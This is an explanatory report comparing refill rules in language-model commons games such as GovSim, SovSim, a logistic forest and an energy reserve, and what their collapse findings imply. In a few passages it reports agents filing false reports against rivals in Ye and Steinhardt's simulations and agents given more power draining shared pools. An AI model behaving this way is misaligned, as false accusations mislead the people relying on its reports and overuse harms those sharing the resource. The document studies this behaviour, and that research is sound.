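# How shared resources refill: regrowth, resets and recovery in language-model commons games and in real commons

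## Why does it matter how a shared resource refills?

A commons is a resource that many can use, where each unit one user takes leaves one fewer for the rest. Fishing grounds, pastures and groundwater are the classic cases, and economists have studied their overuse since the 1950s. In recent years researchers have run fishing simulations with language models as the fishers. Several agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) share a simulated lake, and in many of these experiments they soon take all the fish. Fish stocks refill by breeding, but computing quotas do not. A warning that agents will exhaust shared computing services for the same reason they empty the lake would overlook this difference, though it might still be correct.

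In the introduction to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask the reader to picture many AI assistants sharing a rate-limited API. An API is the interface through which one program requests work from another, and a rate limit caps the requests it will accept in a given time. Each assistant can consume aggressively for its own user or hold back, and if too many consume aggressively, throttling slows the service for everyone. The experiments contain no API. Two of the three games have no stock, and the third models something like a forest. It regrows from what the loggers leave standing, but one round of all-out cutting destroys it for good. In their defence, the difficulty Willis and colleagues want to study is strategic (what to do, as opposed to how to operate an API), and they ask readers to take the results as indicative of risks,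 not as precise predictions.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) makes the link tighter. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. Its wording matters more than a workshop paper's because its intended readers include policymakers and companies that deploy agents.

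Under the heading "Shared resource management failure", Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits, which resets daily. No single agent has a reason to conserve. Together the agents exhaust the pool well before the reset, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent used little. Reid and colleagues call it "the same failure" when agents draw on water in a reservoir or capacity on a transmission line. As a demonstration, they cite GovSim, the best known of the fishing games. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Cooperate or Collapse* that most models in GovSim ran the resource down.

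This is a good argument about incentives. Whoever takes a unit gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the loss. Reid and colleagues add a reason to expect trouble from language models: an agent may read its instructions differently from how its principal meant them, so a concern for the resource that nobody wrote down can be lost entirely. They also don't expect voluntary restraint to help, because organisations whose agents hold back lose out to those whose agents don't. They want the shared environment to enforce limits through prices, quotas, rationing and automatic cut-offs, and neither their argument nor these limits need a theory of how the resource refills.

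They also suggest that organisations could write explicit sustainability goals into their agents' instructions, and this remedy does depend on regrowth. For a lake, the goal is clearly to leave enough fish to breed. It is hard to say what the goal would be for a pool of credits that returns to full at midnight, since any credits an agent saves for tomorrow are wasted.

### One lake and one allowance

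Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish and a pool can hold 100 API credits. The amount available at a given moment is the stock, and the largest possible stock is the carrying capacity, K, which is 100 in both cases. The refill rule determines the next stock from what users left, the time that has passed, or both. In the lake, as in GovSim, the remaining stock doubles each month, up to K. The pool resets to 100 every midnight, and unspent credits expire.

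If five users each take 12 units per round, 60 in all, they leave 40 tons in the lake after the first month, which become 80. In the second month they leave 20, which become 40. In the third they take all 40, and nothing is left to regrow. They can take 60 credits a day from the pool for as long as the provider offers it, with 40 expiring each night. Had they kept to 50 tons a month, they could have gone on using the lake indefinitely, whereas keeping to 50 credits a day would have given them ten fewer credits daily without making the next day's pool any larger.

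This holds only from one day to the next. Within a day the pool is fully a commons, and a harsh one, because credits that one agent spends at nine o'clock are gone at noon and none come back before midnight. For those hours the pool is more like an oil field than a lake, and restraint at nine does help whoever needs credits at noon.

So an API allowance can be called a commons. In *Governing the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) lists mainframe computers alongside fishing grounds and irrigation canals, and counts processor time among the units that users withdraw. API allowances fit her description too. Anthropic, for example, sets limits for a whole organisation, so colleagues' agents draw on the same capacity (*Rate limits*, developer documentation). Ostrom also writes that a renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment.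 Users of the lake can reduce replenishment by leaving too few fish, but using up an API allowance does not reduce what the midnight reset restores.

### Five refill rules

In the table, R is what users leave at the end of a round and K is the carrying capacity. The other letters are constants that set how fast the resource refills.

| Refill rule | Next stock | At an empty stock |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2R, at most K | Stays empty |
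| Logistic regrowth | R + rR(1 − R/K), at most K | Stays empty |
| Clock reset | R until the reset, then K | Stays empty until the reset, then full |
| Constant refill | R + c, at most K | Starts refilling at once, at the usual rate c |
| Refill proportional to the gap | R + a(K − R), with a between 0 and 1 | Refills at its fastest, by aK |

Under doubling and logistic regrowth, R multiplies the whole expression, so an empty stock cannot regrow. Logistic regrowth is the standard simple model of a fish population. Growth is zero when the stock is empty or full and greatest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. This report calls the most a resource can regrow in one round its peak replacement, which fisheries science calls maximum sustainable yield. Peak replacement is 25 tons under logistic regrowth with K at 100 and r at 1, and 50 tons in the doubling lake.

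In the other rows, the refill does not come from the remaining stock. An hourly maximum on requests, such as the one in GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, is a clock-reset allowance. Anthropic's token bucket is an example of constant refill, because capacity returns continuously up to a maximum. A well in wet ground shows refill proportional to the gap, because water seeps in faster when the level is lower. Many models of market depth, the quantity one can buy or sell near the current price, take this form.

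The refill rules differ even when the stock is well above empty. Suppose users leave one more unit than they otherwise would have, while the stock is far from full. In the doubling lake, the next stock is larger by two units. It is larger by one under constant refill, and by less than one under refill proportional to the gap, since a fuller well draws in less water. Under a clock reset, it is no larger at all. In a logistic stock, it is larger by more than one unit only below half capacity. Leaving a unit behind therefore adds more than one unit later only in stocks that breed, and the fishing games test whether agents will hold back for that gain.

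Trust doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. It can run out, but relying on someone who then keeps their word tends to increase it, so use may add to the stock. A betrayal can remove a little trust or nearly all of it, and recovery depends on what the other party does next, so a function of R and time alone can't describe it. Trust also has no obvious unit or carrying capacity. Ostrom's *Reformulating the commons*, presented in 1998, includes trust among the attributes of users that help them manage a commons, but not in its list of the commons they manage.

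### Collapse, exhaustion and lost work

The debate uses the word "collapse" too broadly, for both permanent collapse and temporary exhaustion. In a permanent collapse, the resource does not recover even if everyone stops taking from it, as with the lake with no fish. Temporary exhaustion is an empty stock that refills without any change in users' behaviour, like the credit pool at three in the afternoon.

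Many real problems fall between the two definitions. A doubling lake with 8 tons left will be full again after four months if fishing stops, but the users will empty it if they carry on as before. Recovery depends on their restraint, which makes the fishing games interesting as tests of cooperation. Users of a pool that resets on a clock never face this situation, at least not from one reset to the next.

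Agents can also do badly when there is no stock to deplete. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system that could serve one or two of them. Every round began with the same capacity, whatever had happened before. Larger models overloaded the system 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, though Mori and Johnson say the comparison is not fully controlled. Agents requesting at random, with odds matched to capacity, would have overloaded it 26% to 31% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute the excess to agents reasoning similarly about the same recent history and so making the same choice at once.

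The harm from such an overload depends on what the users were trying to do, because their work can fail even when the resource survives. Fresh credits at midnight come too late for a payroll job that stalled at noon and missed the bank's cut-off. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this sort, in which agents compete for a limited tier of cheap processor time. Some agents can capture it repeatedly by paying to move up the queue, and the others may end up with unfinished jobs, though the processors are undamaged. Temporary exhaustion can cause lost work, but it harms nobody if the pool runs dry at eleven at night, after the last job has finished.

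Underusing a resource can also harm the work that depends on it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two simulated servers, one of which had recovered while its status report still listed it as unavailable. Telling the agents that recovery was possible reduced missed deadlines. But even after the agents shared evidence of what was available, groups built on each of the five models tested left capacity idle. Such caution would have helped in a half-empty lake, where uncaught fish breed, but unused server time is lost.

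In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom wrote that when users of a man-made structure such as a bridge approach its limit, the result is congestion, whereas users of a fishery may also destroy its capacity to produce fish. She added that heavy enough traffic can destroy a bridge too, so whether overuse can destroy a resource does not depend on whether the resource is natural or man-made.

### What might carry over

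Blomquist, Schlager and Tang (1991) made a similar complaint about their own field in *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal*. They objected that writers on policy treated all common-pool resources (CPRs, the technical term for commons) as identical and prescribed the same solution for each, an attitude they called "have CPR, will travel". They compared fisheries, irrigation systems and groundwater basins, and singled out two physical traits that shape which solutions users find: whether the resource's units stay put, and whether the resource can store them so that users can draw on them when needed and not only when they arrive. Storage has a counterpart in API allowances, where much depends on whether unused credits roll over.

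Some recent work on language models is careful on this point. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents on an energy reserve with logistic regrowth, and extended their concern to compute capacity and to rate-limited infrastructure "whose present use changes later availability". The daily credit pool meets that condition only until it resets at midnight, because one day's use doesn't change how many credits are available the next.

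A collapse finding combines the agents' behaviour, meaning how much they took and how early, with the refill rule that turned this behaviour into an empty lake. The rule's effect doesn't carry over to a resource that refills differently. The behaviour might, but even that is uncertain, because the agents in these games know the rule. Piatti and colleagues explain the dynamics in the instructions, and the strategies that Willis and colleagues collected for their forest seem to respond mainly to how much stock remains. An agent that knows its allowance will be full again at midnight may take more than it would from a lake, possibly with good reason.

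The finding that communication reduces overuse could plausibly hold under several refill rules, but a group cannot wipe out its resource within a few rounds if the next stock does not depend on what the group leaves. Most published results fall between these two cases, so for each one we have to ask whether it would hold under a different refill rule.

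## How does the resource regrow in the fishing games, and when does it collapse?

GovSim consists of three games with the same arithmetic, set on a lake, a pasture and a river. In the lake game, five agents share 100 tons of fish, the most the lake can support. All five run on the same language model and start from the same instructions. A game lasts at most twelve months.

At the start of each month, each of the five agents privately requests a catch of any size, up to all the fish in the lake. The simulation carries out the catches at the same time and then publishes how much each agent took. The agents can talk only after that, in ordinary language and about anything they like. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody catches anything again.

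The order of events matters because the agents choose their first catch before they have talked to each other. A nearly empty lake stays empty only because the designers added the five-ton limit. Without it, 4 tons would grow back to 100 within five months by doubling each month, if fishing stopped.

### Half of what is there

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable catch as the most the group can take without making next month's stock smaller than this month's. If the stock is S and the group takes x, the remaining S − x doubles to 2(S − x). This is at least S when x is at most S/2, so the sustainable catch is half the stock. In a full lake, that is 50 tons, or ten per agent.

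Ten tons each is safe only while the lake is full, so agents in this game need to watch the stock as well as each other. If the five agree on ten tons each and one of them takes eleven once, 49 tons are left and the next month starts at 98. If everyone then keeps to ten tons, the shortfall doubles every month: the stock falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, and in the seventh month there are too few fish for the agreed catch. Taking 48 tons instead of 50 in the second month would have left 50 and refilled the lake. Taking half the stock each month from then on would have kept it at 98.

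An agent that cares only about its own catch also has a reason to hold back. If the other four take ten tons each, it can catch the remaining 60 at once, or catch 120 over the twelve months by also taking ten each month. But if it expects the others to take 20 tons each, at most 20 tons would be left, and holding back would save little for later. An empty lake can therefore result from greed, from fear of other agents' greed, or from a failure to work out that half the fish have to stay in the water.

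### Doubling is not logistic regrowth

GovSim's rule is easy to mistake for the logistic regrowth of fisheries science. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, deliberately replaced it with logistic regrowth when they adapted their fishery from GovSim.

The logistic rule in these games goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst. It entered the economics of fishing in 1954 through two publications. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount, the biologist Milner Schaefer modeled how the stock changes, and the economist H. Scott Gordon supplied the argument about incentives. In a fishery open to everyone, boats keep arriving as long as the average boat earns more than it costs, so competition eliminates the profit that a single owner would have protected.

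If R is what users leave, logistic regrowth adds rR(1 − R/K) in the next round. The factor rR stands for breeding: more fish have more young. The factor (1 − R/K) stands for crowding, and shrinks to zero as the lake fills up. To find the peak, one can rewrite the expression as

rK/4 − (r/K)(R − K/2)².

The squared term is never negative, so regrowth is at most rK/4, the peak replacement, and reaches it only when R is K/2. A group therefore gets the largest catch it can repeat for ever by leaving half the capacity in the water each round and taking rK/4.

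Regrowth in GovSim's lake also peaks at half capacity and falls to zero when the lake is empty or full, so its doubling rule is easy to confuse with logistic regrowth. But under doubling, each remaining ton adds another ton until the lake is full and growth stops abruptly, whereas under logistic regrowth each ton adds less as the stock rises.

Two fishing games can have the same capacity and the same largest sustainable catch but leave a group very different amounts of time to notice a mistake. Suppose a logistic lake, with r = 2, has the same 100-ton capacity and 50-ton peak replacement as GovSim's doubling lake. Both lakes refill completely from 50 tons, but from 10 tons the doubling lake adds 10 and the logistic lake adds 18. After one agent once took eleven tons instead of ten, the doubling lake was empty in the seventh month. If everyone again kept to a fixed ten tons otherwise, the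 same slip would take more than four years to empty the logistic lake.

Rational users deplete the resource in Gordon's fishery and in the pasture of Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users would sustain the logistic energy reserve in their game over many rounds at the standard setting, and would drain it only if future rounds counted for less. Agents that drain such a reserve while future rounds still count are therefore acting against their own interests as well as the group's.

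### A forest that needs two thirds of its loggers

An r of 2 is also the value that Willis and colleagues chose for their forest. Their players have only two options. In a group of n, a player who cooperates takes one share of the stock, S/(2n), and a player who defects takes two, S/n. If everybody cooperates, the group cuts half the forest, and if everybody defects, it cuts all of it. What remains, R, becomes R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to the capacity K. (The formula can give more than K when more than half the forest is standing, hence the limit.)

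Suppose now that a constant fraction c of the players cooperates. Together the group takes 1 − c/2 of the stock and leaves R = cS/2. The next stock is then

(cS/2)(3 − cS/K).

For the stock to hold steady, this must equal S. Dividing both sides by S gives (c/2)(3 − cS/K) = 1, and solving for S gives

S = K(3c − 2)/c².

If everyone cooperates, the forest stays at its capacity, K. It settles at about 86% of capacity with 90% cooperating, about 63% with 80%, and only 20% with 70%. The expression reaches zero when two thirds cooperate, and below that the forest dwindles without settling at any level. If half the players cooperate, it falls to 63% of capacity in the second round and to less than 5% by the tenth.

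The threshold depends on regrowth when the stock is low, because crowding then hardly matters and logistic regrowth multiplies whatever remains by 1 + r. Users who take a share h of the stock each round leave 1 − h, so the stock can recover only if (1 − h)(1 + r) is greater than 1, which means h must be less than r/(1 + r). With r = 2, users can take up to two thirds of the forest per round. (The necessary fraction of cooperators is also two thirds, but this is a coincidence.) In GovSim, where the remainder doubles, the limit is half the stock, so the forest can withstand heavier harvesting, at least by this measure.

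If everyone defects in a single round, the forest is destroyed for good. A single cooperator prevents this by leaving a small part standing, and the group could then bring the forest back by cooperating fully. If half the players cooperate, the forest will be nearly worthless after a dozen rounds, but it will not yet have collapsed permanently.

### GovSim's results and later replications

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each five times in each of the three games. GPT-4o's agents kept the resource going for twelve months in eight of fifteen runs (53.3%), the best result. Claude 3 Opus's agents did so in seven runs, GPT-4-turbo's in six, Qwen-110B's in three and GPT-4's in one. No other model's agents in the main table did so in any run. Agents using Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku emptied the resource in the first month of every run, and with four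 more models it lasted less than two months on average.

These figures combine the lake, pasture and river games, and the models did better on the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest the lake is easier because an agent has to reason only about fish, whereas in the pasture it has to track both sheep and grass.

In a further experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to learn to share the resource before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

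Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to think through the long-term effects of their catches. Their main evidence is that survival improved a great deal when they added a sentence to the prompt telling agents that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer have to work it out. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reproducibility Study* that the improvement comes mainly from the number, not the moral principle.

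GovSim's scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, which several newer generations have since replaced. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake game with twelve models, eight of them from the original study. Those eight passed or failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all twelve months in every run, and so did DeepSeek-V3, a newer model whose weights anyone can download. Surviving did not always mean using the lake well, since GPT-4o's agents caught only about 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120.

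GPT-4o-mini's five agents emptied the lake in the first month by taking an equal share of 20 tons each. With the universalization sentence added, they took 10 tons each and the fish lasted the full year. The sentence also extended GPT-3.5's runs from one month to twelve. For these two models, at least, the early collapses look more like a failure to account for regrowth than like greed. The two Llama-2 models emptied the lake in the first month with or without the sentence.

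Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month but cut its catch after the others spoke to it, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it survived in one run out of three. With three, the group failed after one month, before talking could help much.

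In the same study, the results depended heavily on how the task was described, not only on the refill rule. Curvo and colleagues designed one variant to be mathematically equivalent to the lake, but in it the agents share a house where rubbish builds up and removing it takes them time. Eight of eleven models lasted all twelve months in every run, compared with three of twelve on the lake. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as an explanation, and also point out that people commonly rotate household chores, a habit the models may have picked up from their training text.

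Among newer models, size is also less closely linked to whether the resource survives. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original claims about model size, but found that models trained to reason before answering do better than general models of similar scale. Silverio and colleagues found small recent models that sustain the resource, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters, so the claim that only the largest models can do this no longer holds. We can't tell from these results how the strongest models of late 2026 would fish, though it would be surprising if each of the five fishers took a fifth of the whole lake.

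### A pool that pays for restraint

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested more recent models in a game called SovSim, where four agents share a pool of $120 over twelve rounds. In the basic version, all four have equal powers, and each can take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. The money left in the pool then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. As in GovSim, the agents can sustainably take half the stock each round, which is $60 from a full pool, or $15 each.

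Five of the six models in Borah's main table kept this pool going in all five runs: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o3. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two of five. These results are much better than GovSim's, and some of the difference is probably due to progress in the models. But GPT-4o-mini emptied GovSim's lake in a month, and since the model had not changed, its better result here must come from differences between the games.

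The most important difference is the payoff. In GovSim, an agent earns what it catches. In SovSim it earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool, in every round:

payoff = (amount taken)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

An agent that takes $3 more gains 1 from the first term and loses 0.75 from the second, for a net gain of only 0.25. The three others lose 0.75 each. Money left in the pool therefore benefits every agent immediately, before any regrowth. The group would earn the most, 1,440 over twelve rounds, by never taking anything.

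In SovSim, the more cautious agents scored higher. GPT-4o's agents took about 81% of the sustainable amount and earned 1,052 on average, while GPT-5's agents took the full sustainable amount and earned 925. On GovSim's lake, the more cautious group would have earned less. SovSim's payoff has a good basis, since it comes from a 2011 laboratory experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, but it makes success in the symmetric game weaker evidence of restraint than survival in GovSim would be. The $30 limit also helps protect the pool, because no agent can empty it alone.

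Borah mainly studies what happens when one agent gets more power. In the version with a king, three agents take their money first, and the fourth then sees what remains and may take all of it. Regrowth and the payoff formula stayed the same, but GPT-5 went from surviving in every run to surviving in none, and GPT-4o-mini lasted one round. Of the six models, only GPT-4o still survived every time.

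In separate tests, all six models also calculated the next pool from the current one almost perfectly, and GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable catch in all 50 questions. These results do not fit well with the explanation Piatti and colleagues gave for the failures in GovSim. A model can answer questions about the refill rule correctly and still empty the pool when it has the power to do so.

### Large groups in the forest

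Willis and colleagues ask a model once for a strategy in plain English, instead of asking it for a decision every round. They instruct it to act either for the group ("Collective") or for itself ("Selfish"), then have the same model turn the strategy into code. For the forest, they collected 512 strategies per model and attitude from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. These are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and they were run with little reasoning to save money. Because code costs little to run, the researchers could have the strategies play one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 for 20 rounds. Players cannot communicate, and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

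The results depended on the model as well as the mix of Selfish and Collective strategies. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four regardless of how many were Selfish, but in groups of 64, even an all-Collective group reached only half the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well among themselves at every group size, but their results worsened with group size once Selfish strategies were in the majority. Claude's Selfish strategies tended to cut heavily at the start and hold back later, when little forest was likely to be left. The fraction of cooperators is not constant in any of these groups, so the two-thirds threshold is a guide to the conditions they face but does not predict their results.

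Willis and colleagues then simulated what might happen as users copy each other. A population of 512 users starts with different models and attitudes. After several games, each user compares results with a randomly chosen other and is somewhat more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if they earned more. This goes on for 2,000 generations, and the whole simulation runs 100 times. With groups of four, welfare efficiency in the final generations was 91%. With groups of 64 it was 15%. The share of Collective users was 56% in the small groups and 19% in the large ones. (Willis and colleagues ran this evolutionary part only for groups of 4 and 64.)

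Welfare efficiency is 0% when everyone defects in the first round, so the group harvests one full forest and then nothing. It is 100% when everyone cooperates for 19 rounds and clears the forest in the last, which yields 10.5 full forests. The groups at 91% harvested about 9.6 forests' worth of timber, and those at 15% harvested about 2.4.

Group size matters because a single defector does less damage in a larger group, even though the threshold is two thirds for both four players and 64. Suppose one player always defects and everyone else always cooperates. In a group of four, the forest declines towards 44% of capacity, and over 20 rounds the defector earns only about 15% more than it would have by cooperating. In a group of 64, the forest stays above 98%, and the defector earns nearly twice what it would have by cooperating. Users who copy successful players will then copy defection, until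 there are too many defectors for the forest to survive.

Willis and colleagues offer a complementary explanation. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective users by chance, and these groups do so well that others imitate them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64. Both explanations depend on regrowth, since groups that all cooperate do well because their forest is still there in round 20. But Selfish strategies also took over large groups in the two games that have no stock, where efficiency fell to 4% and 23%. So the drift towards selfishness can happen without a forest, though the forest affects what form the damage takes.

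### The rules of other games

The table compares the rules of these games, which differ even though researchers often cite the games together as if they tested the same thing. R is again what users leave after a round. "Limit" is the share of the stock above which harvesting every round makes the stock dwindle away. It is one half under doubling and r/(1 + r) under logistic regrowth.

| Game | Next stock | Peak replacement | Limit | What counts as collapse |
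|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim lake (Piatti and colleagues) | 2R, at most 100 | 50 | 1/2 | Stock below 5 |
| SovSim (Borah) | 2R, at most 120 | 60 | 1/2 | Less than 12 left |
| Forest (Willis and colleagues) | R + 2R(1 − R/K), at most K | K/2 | 2/3 | Nothing left |
| Norm-formation lake (Gupta and colleagues) | R + rR(1 − R/300), with r at 0.2 or 0.6 | 15 or 45 | 1/6 or 3/8 | Stock at a minimum, or one agent starves |
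| Norm-enforcement lake (Ye and Steinhardt) | Logistic, with r = 0.3, starting from 3,000 fish | 0.075K | 3/13 | Stock depleted by overfishing |
| MASTOC-LLM pasture (Tuoti) | Not stated | – | – | Not stated |

The norm-formation lake comes from *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Ten agents share a lake with a capacity of 300 fish, according to the settings listed in the paper's 2025 preprint. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch is proportional to both that effort and the stock. The same effort therefore brings in fewer fish as the lake empties, which slows the decline, whereas in GovSim the last ton is as easy to catch as the first.

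Gupta and colleagues also don't tell their agents how catches affect later stocks, whereas GovSim explains the dynamics to its agents. Gupta and colleagues' agents have to learn the rule from what happens to them and to others, and may therefore fail because they haven't discovered it. Gupta and colleagues chose growth rates that put the lake close to collapse. The next section covers the effects of changing those rates.

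The agents in this game have to eat, and it ends in collapse as soon as one of them starves, even if the lake is full of fish. Some groups of altruistic agents starved because they fished too little. A short survival time can therefore mean that the agents took too much or too little, while in GovSim it can only mean that they took too much.

In Ye and Steinhardt's lake, between 4 and 20 agents fish for 15 rounds and can report one another for breaking the rules, for instance by fishing unsustainably. In the simplest version, any agent that is reported is removed. Half the agents run on a model made less trustworthy by further training on harmful data, such as bad medical advice. These agents often filed false reports to get rid of competitors in two other simulated settings, a social network and a market for chatbots, but their reports on the lake were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt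 suggest that even a badly behaved agent gains from reporting real overfishing, because it shrinks everyone's stock. But agents explicitly told to win at all costs filed many false reports on the lake too.

*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) replaces fishers with three herders who add cows to a shared pasture, remove them or leave their herds unchanged. A cow eats every round until its owner removes it, so a herder's mistake lasts longer than a single large catch. Tuoti's preliminary experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek R1 produced four patterns of collapse, including a "Defection Cascade" and an "Overshoot-Panic". The older simulation that *MASTOC-LLM* builds on has logistic grass growth, but Tuoti's description of the new version gives no regrowth equation, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the herders caused.

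### Apples that need neighbours

All the rules in the table depend only on the total amount left. In the apple-harvest games of reinforcement learning, regrowth also depends on where the remaining apples are. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) introduced a well-known game of this kind, in which players move around a map and collect apples. An eaten apple may grow back in the same place. The chance of this rises with the number of uneaten apples nearby, and is zero if there are none. Piatti and colleagues modelled GovSim's measures on those in the 2017 paper.

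A patch of apples can collapse for good while the rest of the orchard thrives. The next harvest depends on where the remaining apples are as well as how many there are. Twenty apples in one dense patch can replace losses quickly, but the same number cannot replace any if they are too far apart to count as neighbours. Whether a given share of the stock is safe to take also depends on where players pick it. Every patch can still regrow if players take half the apples from each, but if they take the same number by stripping half the patches bare, they lose those patches for the rest of the game.

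## What happens when experimenters change the regrowth?

If agents take a quarter of the stock every round from the 300-fish lake in Gupta and colleagues' norm-formation game, the stock dwindles away at the lower of the game's two growth rates, 0.2, but settles at about 180 fish at the higher rate, 0.6. The agents fish the same way at both rates, so the collapse at the lower rate isn't evidence that they became greedier. To judge whether a finding of collapse applies to other settings, it helps to know whether agents notice slower regrowth and whether they then take less.

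Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this with their shared energy reserve. They changed its growth rate and left the rest of the task alone.

### An energy reserve that refills more slowly

Four households share a reserve that can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can do without. It can store its surplus in its own battery or contribute some to the reserve. At night it uses its battery first, which normally leaves it 2.75 kWh short (11 kWh for all four households), and it can then request the rest from the reserve. If the households request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

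In each run, four copies of the same language model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) make the decisions for one household each. Each agent is told to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts, while limiting how much it buys from the grid and how much it switches off. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The reserve regrows logistically. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues lowered the growth rate in steps, so the most the reserve could regrow in a round fell from 13.75 kWh to 11, then 10, then 9.17. The households' shortfall stayed at 11 kWh. Each model played ten runs at each setting.

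Simple arithmetic already predicts trouble once peak replacement drops below 11. If the households draw a fixed amount D every round, the reserve S can hold steady only where regrowth equals D, so rS(1 − S/K) = D. Writing P for peak replacement, rK/4, the solutions are

S = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − D/P)).

With P at 13.75 and D at 11, the solutions are about 43 and 17 kWh. A reserve that starts above 17 kWh moves towards 43 and stays there, while one that starts below 17 empties. With P at 11, both solutions are 30 kWh. If P is below 11, there is no solution, and households that keep drawing 11 kWh will empty the reserve from any starting level.

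Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion by comparing the reserve at the end of each round with half its capacity, the level at which it regrows fastest. The reserve gap is the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of that level, counting rounds at or above it as zero. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it ended every round empty.

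| Peak replacement (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the slowest setting, the reserve ran down to half a kilowatt-hour or less in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this first happened in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. Once the reserve was empty, the households could restart it only by contributing some of their daytime surplus, and they did not restore it in any run.

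They could have avoided this by using a little less electricity. At the slowest setting, the reserve would have lasted if each household had cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night, and each could have done without three.

### Impatience or habit?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behave like impatient optimisers, protecting today's supply at the expense of their own later supply. They base this on two calculations. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise the group's service over time. In the second, which they call open access, each household maximises only its own service.

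Both calculations need a discount factor, the weight that a household gives to the next round relative to the current one. With a factor of 0.95, the reserve gap is zero at all four settings, even under open access. With a factor of 0.90, the planner still preserves it, but open access produces gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two slower settings. Grok's gaps are almost the same, and those of GPT and Gemini correspond to slightly more patient households. (The calculations consider only simple policies, in which a household always contributes, requests and switches off the same fractions.)

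But households that never weigh the present against the future could also produce Grok's figures. If four households follow the published equations, store all their surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever is missing, the reserve gap is almost zero at the first two settings, about 0.36 at the third and 0.58 at the fourth. So the zeros in the table are weak evidence that agents look after a reserve when they can, because agents that ignored its condition would also have scored zero.

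Another check by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They raised the growth rate to 0.9, close to its highest value in the main experiment, and raised the households' shortfall to 16.2 kWh, so it again exceeded peak replacement by a fifth. Faster regrowth makes saving more worthwhile, and under open access with a factor of 0.90 the gap falls to 0.193. But the agents' gaps rose to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok. Households that request what is missing would have a gap of about 0.72. A still more impatient optimiser might also drain the reserve this far. But the degree of impatience that fits Grok at the slower settings does not fit here, so habit seems the better explanation, at least for Grok.

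Grok's agents did economise, but too late to save the reserve. If the four had kept up their earlier habit after it ran out, they would have bought about 110 kWh from the grid by round 24, but they bought only 28 kWh on average. With the reserve empty, a household can buy less only by switching things off, so the agents must have done this.

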